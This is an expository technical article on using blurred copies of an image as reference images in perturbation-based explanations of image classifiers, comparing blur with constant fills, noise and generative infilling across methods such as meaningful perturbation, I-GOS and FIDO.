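# Blurred copies of an image as reference images in explanations of image classifiers

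## What a reference image is and what Gaussian blur does to a picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "heron" or "school bus". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading those weights why a picture got a particular score. Some explanation methods therefore change part of the picture, run the classifier again, and record how much the class score changes. If covering the heron's head halves the "heron" score, the head mattered to that score. The output is usually a heat map of attributions, which are scores for how important each pixel or region is to one class.

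When part of a picture is removed, such as a head, other pixels have to replace it. The picture that supplies them is called the reference image (papers also call it the baseline, the background or the fill). A common choice is a blurred copy of the original picture, though researchers disagree about whether it is a good one.

### Why every removal is a replacement

ResNet-50, a standard classifier in this literature, takes an array of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Its first layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the products. No value in the array can mark a pixel as missing. The program fails if some numbers are left out, and zeros put in their place represent a colour.

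Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, catalogue 26 methods that explain models by removing inputs. By their definition, true removal requires a function whose output does not depend on the missing values. A few methods achieve this by training a separate model for each set of inputs. Someone with only one trained classifier that takes a fixed-size input can only replace the missing values with other values.

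The replacement follows a simple formula, which Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, write out in full:

composite = mask × input + (1 − mask) × reference image

The mask is an array of values from 0 to 1, one per pixel, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and a value of 0 swaps in the reference pixel. Values in between mix the two. If the original brightness is 200, the reference brightness 120 and the mask value 0.25, the composite gets 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. (For blur, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the mask value set the strength of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing two finished pictures.)

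The usual reference images are these:

- A constant colour: black (0 in every channel), mid-grey (127) or white (255).
- An average colour. This can be one colour for the whole dataset. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, instead averaged all images at each position, which gives the top of the frame brighter values because photographs often have sky there.
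- Noise, meaning a random colour for each pixel. Samek and colleagues tried uniformly random colours and also colours from a distribution that they fitted to the statistics of real images.
- A blurred copy of the input, or blurred reference for short.
- Generated content, where a generative model predicts the missing region from its surroundings. The name for this is infilling.

Only the blurred copy and the generated content depend on the picture being explained. A generative model produces its content from the pixels that remain, whereas the blurred copy also uses the pixels that were meant to be removed.

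Two papers can both report "setting pixels to zero" but use different reference images, because many classifiers subtract an average colour from the picture before the first layer. Brunke and colleagues point out that multiplying by the mask after this subtraction fills the hole with the average colour, since that is the colour the subtraction turns into zero. Multiplying before the subtraction makes the hole black.

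In an invented example of occlusion, a classifier gives a photograph of a heron among reeds a score of 0.90 for "heron". Filling the head with mid-grey lowers the score to 0.30, so the head gets an attribution of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Filling a patch of reeds with the same grey instead raises the score to 0.93, so the reeds get −0.03, which means they counted slightly against "heron". If the head is filled from a blurred copy of the photograph rather than with grey, the score drops only to 0.55, and the head's attribution is 0.35.

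Both tests remove the head from the same photograph and use the same classifier, yet one attribution is nearly twice the other. The blur may have left some of what the classifier was using, or the grey patch may have disrupted the classification by adding a hard-edged shape that no heron has. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the two scores alone, and much of the dispute over blur is an attempt to do so.

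### Gaussian blur as a weighted average

A Gaussian blur gives each pixel a new value, the weighted average of the pixels around it, itself included. The weights follow a bell curve:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ, the blur width, is the standard deviation of the curve in pixels. A neighbour at distance σ gets 61% of the central pixel's weight, one at 2σ gets 14%, and one at 3σ about 1%. The weights add up to 1, so a patch of uniformly blue sky stays the same blue.

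Several groups have used a blur width of σ = 10 pixels. At this width, the central pixel has a weight of 1/(200π), or 0.16%, so a pixel contributes almost nothing to its own blurred value. A disc around it with a radius of 20 pixels contains 86% of the weight, and one with a radius of 30 pixels contains 99%.

The blurred fill depends on the size of the region the mask removes. If the mask removes a disc with a radius of 5 pixels, the blurred reference at the disc's centre takes 12% of its value from the removed pixels and 88% from the surroundings, so the fill looks like a patch of background. If the radius is 30 pixels, 99% of the value at the centre comes from the removed object itself, and the fill looks like a smooth patch of the object's average colour.

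Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, explains what distinguishes the Gaussian from other smoothing kernels. Along a one-dimensional signal, widening a Gaussian blur never creates a new peak or trough. In any number of dimensions, existing peaks can only get lower and existing troughs can only get higher. In that sense the blurred copy is always a simplification of the original. This guarantee doesn't extend to a composite, which also has a boundary where sharp pixels meet blurred ones. Lindeberg's comparisons also show that the continuous formulas describe the discrete version well once σ exceeds about one pixel, so the arithmetic here is safe at σ = 10.

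### Which details survive

The other way to describe a blur is by the fineness of the detail that it lets through. Any picture is a sum of wave-like stripe patterns, some broad and some fine. Let f be the frequency of one such pattern in cycles per pixel, so that its stripes repeat every 1/f pixels. Blurring leaves the stripes where they are and multiplies their contrast by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its waves, turns blurring into multiplication. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) shows in its preliminaries that the transform of the Gaussian kernel is exp(−σ²ξ²/2), with ξ in radians per pixel. Substituting ξ = 2πf gives the expression above.

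Contrast falls to one half where 2π²σ²f² = ln 2, which gives f = 0.187/σ, or a period of 5.34σ. At σ = 10 that is about 53 pixels, roughly a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image. The falloff on the fine side is steep:

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left at σ = 10 | A swing of ±50 brightness levels becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 96% | ±48 |
| 112 pixels | 85% | ±43 |
| 56 pixels | 53% | ±27 |
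| 28 pixels | 8% | ±4 |
| 14 pixels | 0.004% | ±0.002 |

Blurring at this width removes feather texture and the outline of an eye. The loss is permanent if the blurred copy is saved as an ordinary 8-bit image file, because rounding erases a swing of 0.002 levels. A pale bird 100 pixels tall against dark water remains visible as a pale smudge. Covert and colleagues give mountains as their example of an object too large for blur to remove. They do not count blurring as full removal, because the blurred pixels still depend on the originals.

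Doubling σ doubles every length in the first column, so at σ = 20 the half-contrast period is 107 pixels. At σ = 0 the blurred reference is the original picture, so substituting it changes nothing, and at a very large σ it approaches a single flat colour. Because the reference varies this much with σ, claims about blur mean little unless they state the width.

### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an attribution method based on random masks. It also defined two scores, including the deletion score, that are the usual check on whether a method's attributions are right.

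1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the original picture and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with those of the reference image and record the probability again. Carry on down the ranking until only the reference image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

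A good ranking puts the important pixels first, so the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small, which means a lower deletion score is better. To compute the insertion score, one starts from the full reference image, restores the original pixels in the same order, and takes the area under the rising curve. Here a higher score is better. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that both scores lie between 0 and 1.

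In an invented example, an image is divided into four equal blocks of pixels, which are deleted one at a time. Deleting them in the order given by one ranking lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so the area under the curve is 0.31. Another ranking of the same blocks gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0, for an area of 0.60. The first ranking has the better deletion score because its area is smaller.

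Samek and colleagues had proposed the procedure three years earlier as "most relevant first" (MoRF). They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 squares (15.7% of the picture), and averaged the drop in score, so a larger average was better. Their companion procedure, "least relevant first" (LeRF), starts with the least important part of the picture and is the insertion procedure in reverse. Replacing the least important 75% of the pixels produces the same image as restoring the most important 25% over the same reference image, so the two curves are mirror images with equal areas. Brunke and colleagues use this equivalence to justify testing only MoRF and LeRF.

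Every point on these curves, except the untouched original, comes from an image that contains reference pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a heavily blurred copy for insertion, so their two scores use different reference images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real picture and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts far from it, at an arbitrary image (solid black in that paper).

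### The natural-image manifold

"Close" and "a long way off" refer to the space of all possible pixel arrays. An array of 150,528 colour values chosen at random is almost always coloured static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, edges continue, and the light has a source. Photographs therefore occupy a tiny part of the space, which researchers call the natural-image manifold. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface inside a larger space. The idea is that small changes of light or viewpoint turn one photograph into another without leaving the surface. Nobody has an equation for this manifold, so claims that an image lies "on" or "off" it are always somewhat imprecise.

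An image is out of distribution for a classifier when it is unlike the images in the training set, so even an ordinary photograph can be out of distribution. Samek and colleagues took a classifier trained on one collection of scene photographs, MIT Places, and ran it on another, SUN397. They describe the SUN397 photographs as lying outside the data manifold.

The distinction matters because training shapes a classifier's behaviour only around the training images, and elsewhere its scores can be close to arbitrary. Fong and Vedaldi observe that inputs which provoke nonsensical outputs would almost never occur in a network's normal operation, which is what they want to explain. For Samek and colleagues, an ideal replacement removes information, adds no false structure, and keeps the picture near the data manifold. These requirements conflict, since random noise removes a great deal of information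 but doesn't look like a photograph, while an unchanged picture stays on the manifold but loses no information.

There are three responses to this tension. Supporters of blur say that it removes recognisable detail but leaves a picture that a badly focused camera might have taken. Critics prefer to replace the removed region with content from a generative model, an image computed for the particular classifier, or a plain fill, with the classifier retrained to handle it. Others deny that there is a best reference image. They argue that comparing a picture with a black image and comparing it with its own blurred copy are different questions, and that the user has to decide which one to ask.

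The three camps disagree on four questions. Does blurring remove the evidence that the classifier used for the class? Does a partly blurred picture still resemble the training images? How much does an explanation change when only the reference image changes? Can deletion and insertion scores be used to decide which reference image is best, given that computing them also requires a reference image?

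## The case for blurring as the way to delete part of an image

Fong and Vedaldi published the fullest argument for blur in 2017. They wanted to find the smallest part of a picture that a classifier depends on, so they needed a way to delete parts of it. They considered a constant colour, noise and blur, and made blur their standard choice. Their argument begins by asking what an explanation of a classifier is supposed to tell people.

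### Why the kind of change matters

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond to certain inputs. One such rule is "Rotating the picture leaves the score unchanged." Anyone can test it by rotating pictures, and how often the prediction fails measures how faithful the explanation is.

Such a rule holds only for the change it names, in this case rotation. They use the gradient, an older kind of heat map, to show what happens when nobody chooses the change carefully. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score rises as that pixel's value increases, and large values are supposed to mark important pixels. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is then the list of weights, so a heron and a school bus get identical heat maps. If the change is deletion instead, with each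 pixel fading to zero, a pixel's importance becomes its weight times its own value, so the map depends on the picture.

A heat map made by deleting regions therefore shows how the classifier responds to one particular way of deleting them. To learn how a classifier behaves on photographs, one should delete regions in a way that could plausibly occur in a photograph. Fong and Vedaldi would have liked to simulate such effects properly, but they lacked the necessary model of how the image was formed. They treat constant colour, noise and blur as rough stand-ins. Of the three, blur is the most familiar from ordinary photography because it resembles the effect of an out-of-focus lens, although a lens rarely blurs only one part of an object, such as a bird's head.

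### Two masks that went wrong

The other half of the argument concerns the search for the mask. Older occlusion methods slide a fixed square across the picture. Fong and Vedaldi use an optimisation program that adjusts every value of the mask to lower the class score as much as possible while deleting as little as possible. Such a free search can also produce patterns that disrupt the classifier without hiding the object. The danger is the same as with adversarial examples, which are pictures with very small, calculated changes that make a network misclassify them.

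They show two cases where this happened, both with GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. In the first, the network had correctly recognised a photograph of a cup with high confidence. The search, which used constant colour, noise and blur jointly, produced a mask of intricate swirls along the cup's rim, after which the network no longer recognised the picture. In the second, the object was a pole against the sky. The search, which used only a constant colour, left the pole unchanged and put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky.

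A constant colour makes this easy. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 210 and the fill is mid-grey, 127. Wherever the mask switches from 1 to 0, it creates an edge with a step of 83 levels, so the search can in effect draw any shape on the blank sky. If the fill is a blurred copy instead, it might replace a pixel of brightness 210 with one of 209. The same mask then creates an edge of one level, which hardly changes the picture. Noise has the same weakness as grey because it can put strong contrasts anywhere. Fong and Vedaldi claim only that constant colours and noise create such artefacts more easily than blur does, which is plausible for these reasons.

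The sky run is the better evidence of the two printed cases, because it used the method's standard penalties for large and ragged masks. The cup run penalised such masks only a tenth as heavily. It also used blur along with the other two replacements, so the swirls can't count against those two alone. The sky run is still only one picture, with no blur-only mask for the same photograph to compare it with.

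### The replacements as formulas

Here x is the original picture and m(u) is the mask value of pixel u. The constant colour and the noise use the composite formula from the previous section. The constant is an average colour, and the noise is drawn separately for each pixel from a Gaussian distribution. Blur uses a different formula, which replaces pixel u with the Gaussian-weighted average of x around it. The blur width is σ₀·(1 − m(u)), where σ₀ = 10 pixels.

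The paper prints the blur width as σ₀·m(u), which must be a mistake. Pixels with m = 1 would get the strongest blur, although the composite formula keeps those pixels. The search would also be pointless, because a mask of 1 everywhere would blur the whole image and still count as deleting nothing. Two years later, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) gave the width as σ_max·(1 − m(u)), which the formula above follows.

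### What the search minimises

Fong and Vedaldi describe two games. In the deletion game, the program looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse:

minimise λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(Φ(x; m))

Here Φ(x; m) is the picture after the replacement, f is the classifier's probability for the class, and λ₁ sets the price of deleting a pixel. The preservation game goes the other way and looks for the smallest part that is enough on its own to keep the score up:

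minimise λ₁ · Σ m(u) − f(Φ(x; m))

The games can give different answers. If a picture shows two herons, keeping either one may be enough to preserve the score, but destroying it may require deleting both. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, found that deletion gave better-looking heat maps. They attributed this to difficult pictures where the score is low to begin with. There is always some evidence to delete, but raising a low score may be hard without introducing artefacts.

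The bare deletion objective is the one that attracts swirls and sky shapes, so the full version adds two safeguards:

minimise λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[ f(Φ(x shifted by τ; M)) ]

The middle term is the total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values and so discourages intricate patterns. The last term is the class probability averaged over small random shifts τ between the image and the mask. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels has little effect on this average. M is a smooth enlargement of a coarse mask m, so it cannot contain fine patterns.

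With the standard settings, a run goes as follows.

1. Start from a disc in the middle of the picture, choosing the smallest radius that achieves at least 99% of the score drop that blurring the whole picture would cause. Soften the disc's edge, because a hard edge might itself trigger artefacts, and shrink the result to a mask of 28 × 28 cells.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224 × 224 pixels and smooth it with a Gaussian of σ = 5.
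3. Shift mask and picture against each other by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3, blur the picture as the mask dictates, and run GoogLeNet on it.
4. Compute how the objective would respond to a small change in each cell, and adjust the cells accordingly. Repeat for 300 steps.

The penalties use λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. If the first sum runs over the 784 cells of the coarse mask, deleting the entire picture adds a penalty of 0.078, which is small next to a probability that can fall by almost 1. The exponent of 3 has a larger effect on the mask's appearance. A jump from 1 to 0 between neighbouring cells adds 0.01, while spreading the same drop evenly over four steps adds 4 × 0.25³ × 0.01, or a sixteenth as much. The masks therefore tend to have soft borders, where many pixels have values between 0 and 1.

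### What happens to half-deleted pixels

Mask values between 0 and 1 matter because there are two ways to blur a pixel by half. Fong and Vedaldi's formula narrows the blur kernel, so a mask value of 0.5 gives a blur width of 5 pixels instead of 10. The composite formula mixes the original image with one copy blurred at σ = 10, so a mask value of 0.5 gives each pixel the average of its original and fully blurred values.

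The contrast formula for Gaussian blur shows how much of each pattern survives, assuming that the mask stays at 0.5 over a region much wider than the kernel:

| Stripes repeat every | Kernel at half width (σ = 5) | Half original, half blurred copy | Full blur (σ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.7% | 50% | practically 0% |
| 20 pixels | 29% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 40 pixels | 73% | 65% | 29% |
| 80 pixels | 93% | 87% | 73% |

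A cross-fade at 0.5 never reduces contrast below 50%, because half of the sharp picture remains. It looks like a double exposure, with faint but crisp feathers over a smudge. The narrower kernel leaves less contrast than the cross-fade in details with a period below about 28 pixels and more in larger ones, so it nearly removes the feathers but preserves more of the bird's broad shape.

Only the changing kernel behaves like a lens going out of focus, so it is the version that fits the argument about plausible imaging effects. It takes more computation, since each pixel may need its own kernel. Fong and colleagues avoid this by making a stack of copies at increasing blur widths, from none to the maximum. They then interpolate each pixel between the two copies nearest to the width that the mask specifies. If the stack held only the original and the fully blurred copy, this method would be the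 same as the plain cross-fade.

When mask values are all 0 or 1, the two methods produce nearly the same image. The results differ in soft borders, which the smoothness penalty encourages, and during the search, when many values have not yet reached 0 or 1. The classifiers in two papers that both report "Gaussian blur, σ = 10" may therefore have received rather different images.

### The experiments of 2017

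Fong and Vedaldi tested whether masks found with blur would also work with other replacements. They smoothed the masks further and cut them off at various thresholds, so that every pixel was either kept or deleted. They then applied the masks to 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with constant colour, noise and blur in turn. The class probability fell quickly with all three as the threshold rose and the deleted area grew. This is decent evidence that the masks marked regions that matter to the classifier, rather than reflecting some peculiarity of blur. It doesn't show that blur finds better regions than the alternatives would. To test that, they would have had to search for masks using constant colour or noise too, and run the same test on those masks.

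Another experiment compared how small a deletion each method needed to suppress the class. The researchers drew the tightest box around the most important part of each heat map, blurred everything inside it, and measured the class's probability. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average for target drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. However, the masks had also been found using blur, which gave them an advantage over the competing heat maps.

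Contrastive excitation backpropagation, a heat-map technique, marked the rear bumper of a truck as important, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on Fong and Vedaldi's mask suppressed that probability. On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They then looked through ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

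They also compared eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures from 76 classes of animal. In every class, the masks on average deleted eyes more strongly than feet, though the gap was large for tigers and close to zero for bison. This may be because eyes are more distinctive, or because an eye is a small, high-contrast detail of the kind that a 10-pixel blur erases. The comparison used no second kind of replacement, so it can't separate the two explanations.

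The result that comes closest to a direct test of blur against a constant colour is from the pointing game. A heat map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each, the precision was as follows:

| Method | All pictures (%) | Difficult pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 27.93 | 17.86 |
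| Learned blur mask | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Plain occlusion | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Occlusion with soft blurred circles | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 50.95 | 41.99 |

Fong and Vedaldi read the small gain of the blurred circles over plain occlusion as a sign that blur was a sound choice, even though their own masks did worse than either. The comparison can't show this, because more than the fill changed. Plain occlusion used hard-edged squares, 35 pixels on a side, in the average colour, while the blurred version used soft-edged circles 35 pixels across. Fong and Vedaldi themselves had expected both the blur and the softening to help. The circles were also smaller, at about 960 square pixels against 1,225, and softening them with σ = 10 reduced the effect even at the centre, to 78% of full strength. The gain of 0.91 percentage points could have come from any of these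 changes. The obvious control would have been the same soft-edged circles filled with the average colour.

### Later methods that kept the blur

The answer to the 2017 objective depends on λ₁ and λ₂, and nobody can say what their right values are, because a probability, an area and a measure of raggedness have no common unit. Fong and colleagues removed this problem by fixing the area. Their program finds the mask that best preserves the score while keeping exactly 5% of the picture, then does the same for 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The explanation is the smallest of these masks that matches the score of the untouched picture, and they call it an extremal perturbation.

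To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalises any departure from the ideal list. For a mask of ten cells and an area of 20%, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones. Smoothness now comes from how the mask is built rather than from a penalty. The method spreads the values of a coarser mask with a smooth kernel and takes the largest contribution at each pixel, so a cell set to 1 stays at 1 while the values around it fall off gradually. On a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the pixels gave a higher score than keeping all of them. Across ImageNet's validation pictures, the score did not fall as the preserved area grew to the chosen size in 98.45% of cases.

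Fong and colleagues kept blur from the older method and now used the stack of blurred copies. They mention fading to black as an alternative but use blur in their experiments on pictures. Some of their illustrations show the removed area in black for clarity, although the classifier received a blurred one. When they mask the network's internal signals instead of the picture, they scale those signals towards zero, because the photographic argument doesn't apply there. They also released their implementation in TorchRay, a software library that includes several competing methods, which made the approach easy to reuse.

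In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) at Oregon State University kept the blur for a more technical reason. They wanted to stop the search from getting stuck at masks that no small adjustment can improve but that are far from the best. Their method, I-GOS, borrows from integrated gradients, a technique that adds up gradients along a path between a reference image and the input. At each step, I-GOS averages the gradients at about 20 points between the current mask and complete deletion, so the search moves towards complete deletion instead of following the local gradient. It typically finishes in about 13 steps, and at full resolution it took 6 seconds per picture, compared with 17 for the 2017 method.

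The class score on the destination image has to be close to its minimum. The blur must therefore be strong enough to prevent recognition, a condition that isn't part of the lens argument. Qi and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes still had some confidence in the class when given the blurred image that Petsiuk and colleagues used for their insertion score, so they blurred more heavily. They used the cross-fade with a single blurred copy, although they describe their choice of blur as following Fong and Vedaldi.

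Their tests also show how much of the protection against artefacts comes from blur. They ran I-GOS with individual safeguards switched off, on the classifier VGG19, with masks at the full 224 × 224 resolution and a blurred reference throughout:

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Without the total variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
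| Without random noise added to the picture | 0.056 | 0.419 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the masks became slightly better at destroying the score and much worse at preserving it. Qi and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of an adversarial mask, one that breaks recognition without covering what the classifier recognises. Using a blurred reference throughout did not prevent this. With coarse masks of 28 × 28 cells, dropping the penalty did much less harm (0.570 fell to 0.518), so low resolution provides some of the same protection. The test did not include a grey or noisy reference, so it does not show how much protection blur itself provides.

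*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the Oregon State group of its own work, says the group uses blur because filling with black or grey puts a coloured border around every deleted region, and convolutional networks respond strongly to such borders. The review also says that a heavily blurred reference significantly improved insertion scores. It gives no figures, but cites Fong and Vedaldi, whose work is older than the insertion score, and Petsiuk and colleagues. The group also checks that the classifier's confidence in the fully blurred picture is near zero.

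The same review describes iGOS++, the successor to I-GOS. I-GOS often found masks that damaged an object's features without covering them all, so the masked area alone was not enough for recognition. iGOS++ therefore lowers the score of the picture with the important region blurred and also raises the score of the picture in which only that region is sharp. Insertion scores rose from 59% to 72% at the finer resolutions. Since iGOS++ optimises something very close to the insertion score, that gain is weak evidence about the choice of blur.

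The best result from iGOS++ came from chest X-rays. In tests on a network trained on more than 10,000 images to diagnose COVID-19, it sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the X-ray. When the researchers left a character sharp and blurred the chest, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. A blurred chest keeps its broad shading, so this test alone leaves some doubt about what the network was using. The researchers then removed the characters from the data, and the classifiers did significantly better on new images. This result is more convincing because it does not depend on any reference image.

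These methods are prominent, but blurring was never universal. In the catalogue by Covert and colleagues, only the 2017 method and extremal perturbations remove features by blurring. Most of the other image methods listed there use zeros or another fixed value.

### Blurred references without a mask

Blurred copies also serve as references in methods that never build a partly blurred picture. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced one such method, DeepLIFT. It runs the network once on the input and once on a reference input, and records the difference in every internal unit's activation. It then works back from the output, dividing the difference in score among the pixels. If the photograph scores 12 and the reference scores 3, the pixels' attributions add up to 9.

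With a blurred reference, those 9 points go to the differences between the sharp and blurred pictures, which are mostly edges and texture. There is no mask, so there are no borders between sharp and replaced pixels, and the argument against grey borders doesn't apply. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use black, the background of those images, and they add that several references may sometimes be better than one.

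Later guides extended this advice to photographs. *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists a black image, the average training image and a blurred version of the input as suggested references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a package that includes DeepLIFT, calls the background colour and blurred copies reasonable choices. It also warns that, apart from the rule for the network's non-linear units, the reference is DeepLIFT's only crucial setting.

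*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) applies blur to integrated gradients with a changing kernel, similar to the one from 2017. Ordinary integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the input, so with a black reference the picture gradually brightens. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred picture and reduces the blur width step by step until the picture is sharp, adding up gradients on the way. Each picture along this path is blurred evenly, so the method avoids both the overlapping images of a cross-fade and the borders of a mask. The user has to choose a starting width large enough that the blurred picture contains no information.

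## The case for replacing blur with generated content, a model-specific image or retraining

A blurred reference image often fails to hide what the classifier uses when the blur is of the usual width. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, blurred 2,000 whole photographs at σ = 10 and found that the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Critics of blur propose infilling, using a reference image computed for the particular classifier, or changing the classifier itself.

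### Averaging over what could have been there

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, treat a removed region as something the classifier did not get to see. The rest of the picture still limits what the region could contain. Above a heron's neck there is probably a heron's head, and almost certainly no school bus. The score without the region is therefore the average score over everything that could plausibly fill it:

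p(c | x_kept) = E[ p(c | x_kept, x_r) ], with x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_kept)

Here c is the class, x_r is the content of the removed region, and x_kept is the remaining pixels. E is a conditional expectation, which averages over possible values of x_r, weighting each by its probability given x_kept.

In an invented example, a photograph scores 0.90 for "heron" and the mask removes the head. Given the neck, body and reeds, 70% of plausible fillings show a heron's head and score 0.88, 20% show an egret's head and score 0.30, and 10% show only reeds and score 0.20. The average is 0.70, so the head gets an attribution of 0.20. This is small for a head because the neck and body already make a heron's head likely.

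A blurred fill would reuse the pixels of the head itself, whereas these fillings take nothing from them.

Nobody knows the true distribution p(x_r | x_kept), so these methods use a generative model to approximate it. In practice, they also mostly skip averaging over many fillings. Agarwal and Nguyen use the single picture their generator returns. Chang and colleagues draw one filling for each mask they try, and with one of their generators they found that its average prediction worked better than random draws. A classifier's score for an average picture is generally not its average score over many pictures, so these methods only approximate the formula.

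### How Chang and colleagues tested infilling

Their method is called FIDO, for filling in the "dropout" region. It gives every pixel its own probability of being kept. At each step it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier on the results, and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

E[ −s(composite) + λ · (number of pixels kept) ]

where s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p), and λ is 0.001. After 300 batches, which take about a minute per picture, the probabilities themselves are the heat map. (The paper's formula counts the deleted pixels in the penalty, which must be a slip, since keeping the whole picture would then be the perfect answer.)

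Each mask drawn this way either keeps a pixel or drops it. A generator needs a binary mask like this because its input must specify which pixels are missing, whereas blur can handle a mask value of 0.5. When Chang and colleagues put their generator into Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, they had to use a threshold to make the soft masks binary. On 1,000 images, the error in locating the object ranged from 57.5% to 90.2%, depending on the threshold.

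The comparison with blur is unusually well controlled, because FIDO can run with any fill while everything else stays the same. Chang and colleagues compared fills this way for a ResNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using two scores. The localisation error is the share of pictures where a box drawn around the heat map fails to match the labelled object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the picture to that box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The metric equals log(area of the box) − log(probability of the class), where the area is a fraction of the picture, with a minimum of 0.05. Lower is better, and a box covering half the picture gets 0 if the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.5 on the crop.

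| Fill used by FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred copy, σ = 10 | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average of the kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a generator) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention (a stronger generator) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator scores best by a wide margin on the saliency metric but worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues reply that its maps highlight small, informative areas, while people draw boxes around whole objects. That is a fair reply, and the localisation test is weak anyway, because a box placed in the middle of the image regardless of its content has an error of 46.9%, lower than the blurred copy's. The saliency metric is also biased, because it favours methods that produce small boxes.

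The fourth row uses a crude smoothing filter that replaces each removed pixel with the average of the kept pixels in a 15 × 15 window. It needs no trained generator, and it beats the blurred copy on both scores. Some of the benefit credited to generative models may therefore come from not using the removed pixels to compute their own replacements, as blur does. But the window is also smaller than the blur, so its size may account for some of the difference.

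Chang and colleagues also measured, on 1,533 pictures, how many of the highest-ranked pixels they had to replace to suppress the class. Maps made with the Contextual Attention generator required the fewest replacements. However, the test used the same generator to fill in the replaced pixels, which gave those maps the same kind of advantage that blur had in the 2017 experiments. They acknowledge this, and point out that maps made with the other two fills based on surrounding pixels also did better than those made with grey, blur or noise.

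### Infilling against grey and blur in three methods

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether infilling would improve methods already in use by changing only the fill in three of them. The first slides a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels over the picture. The second, LIME, divides the picture into small areas of similar colour, greys out random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The third, MP2, is their own simplification of Fong and Vedaldi's search and uses blur at σ = 10. It starts with nothing removed and, at each step, deletes the two mask cells with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance. The infiller was DeepFill-v1, the Contextual Attention network that Chang and colleagues had used.

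| Method | Original fill | Localisation error, original → infilled | Deletion score, original → infilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | Grey | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 |
| MP2 | Blur | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 |

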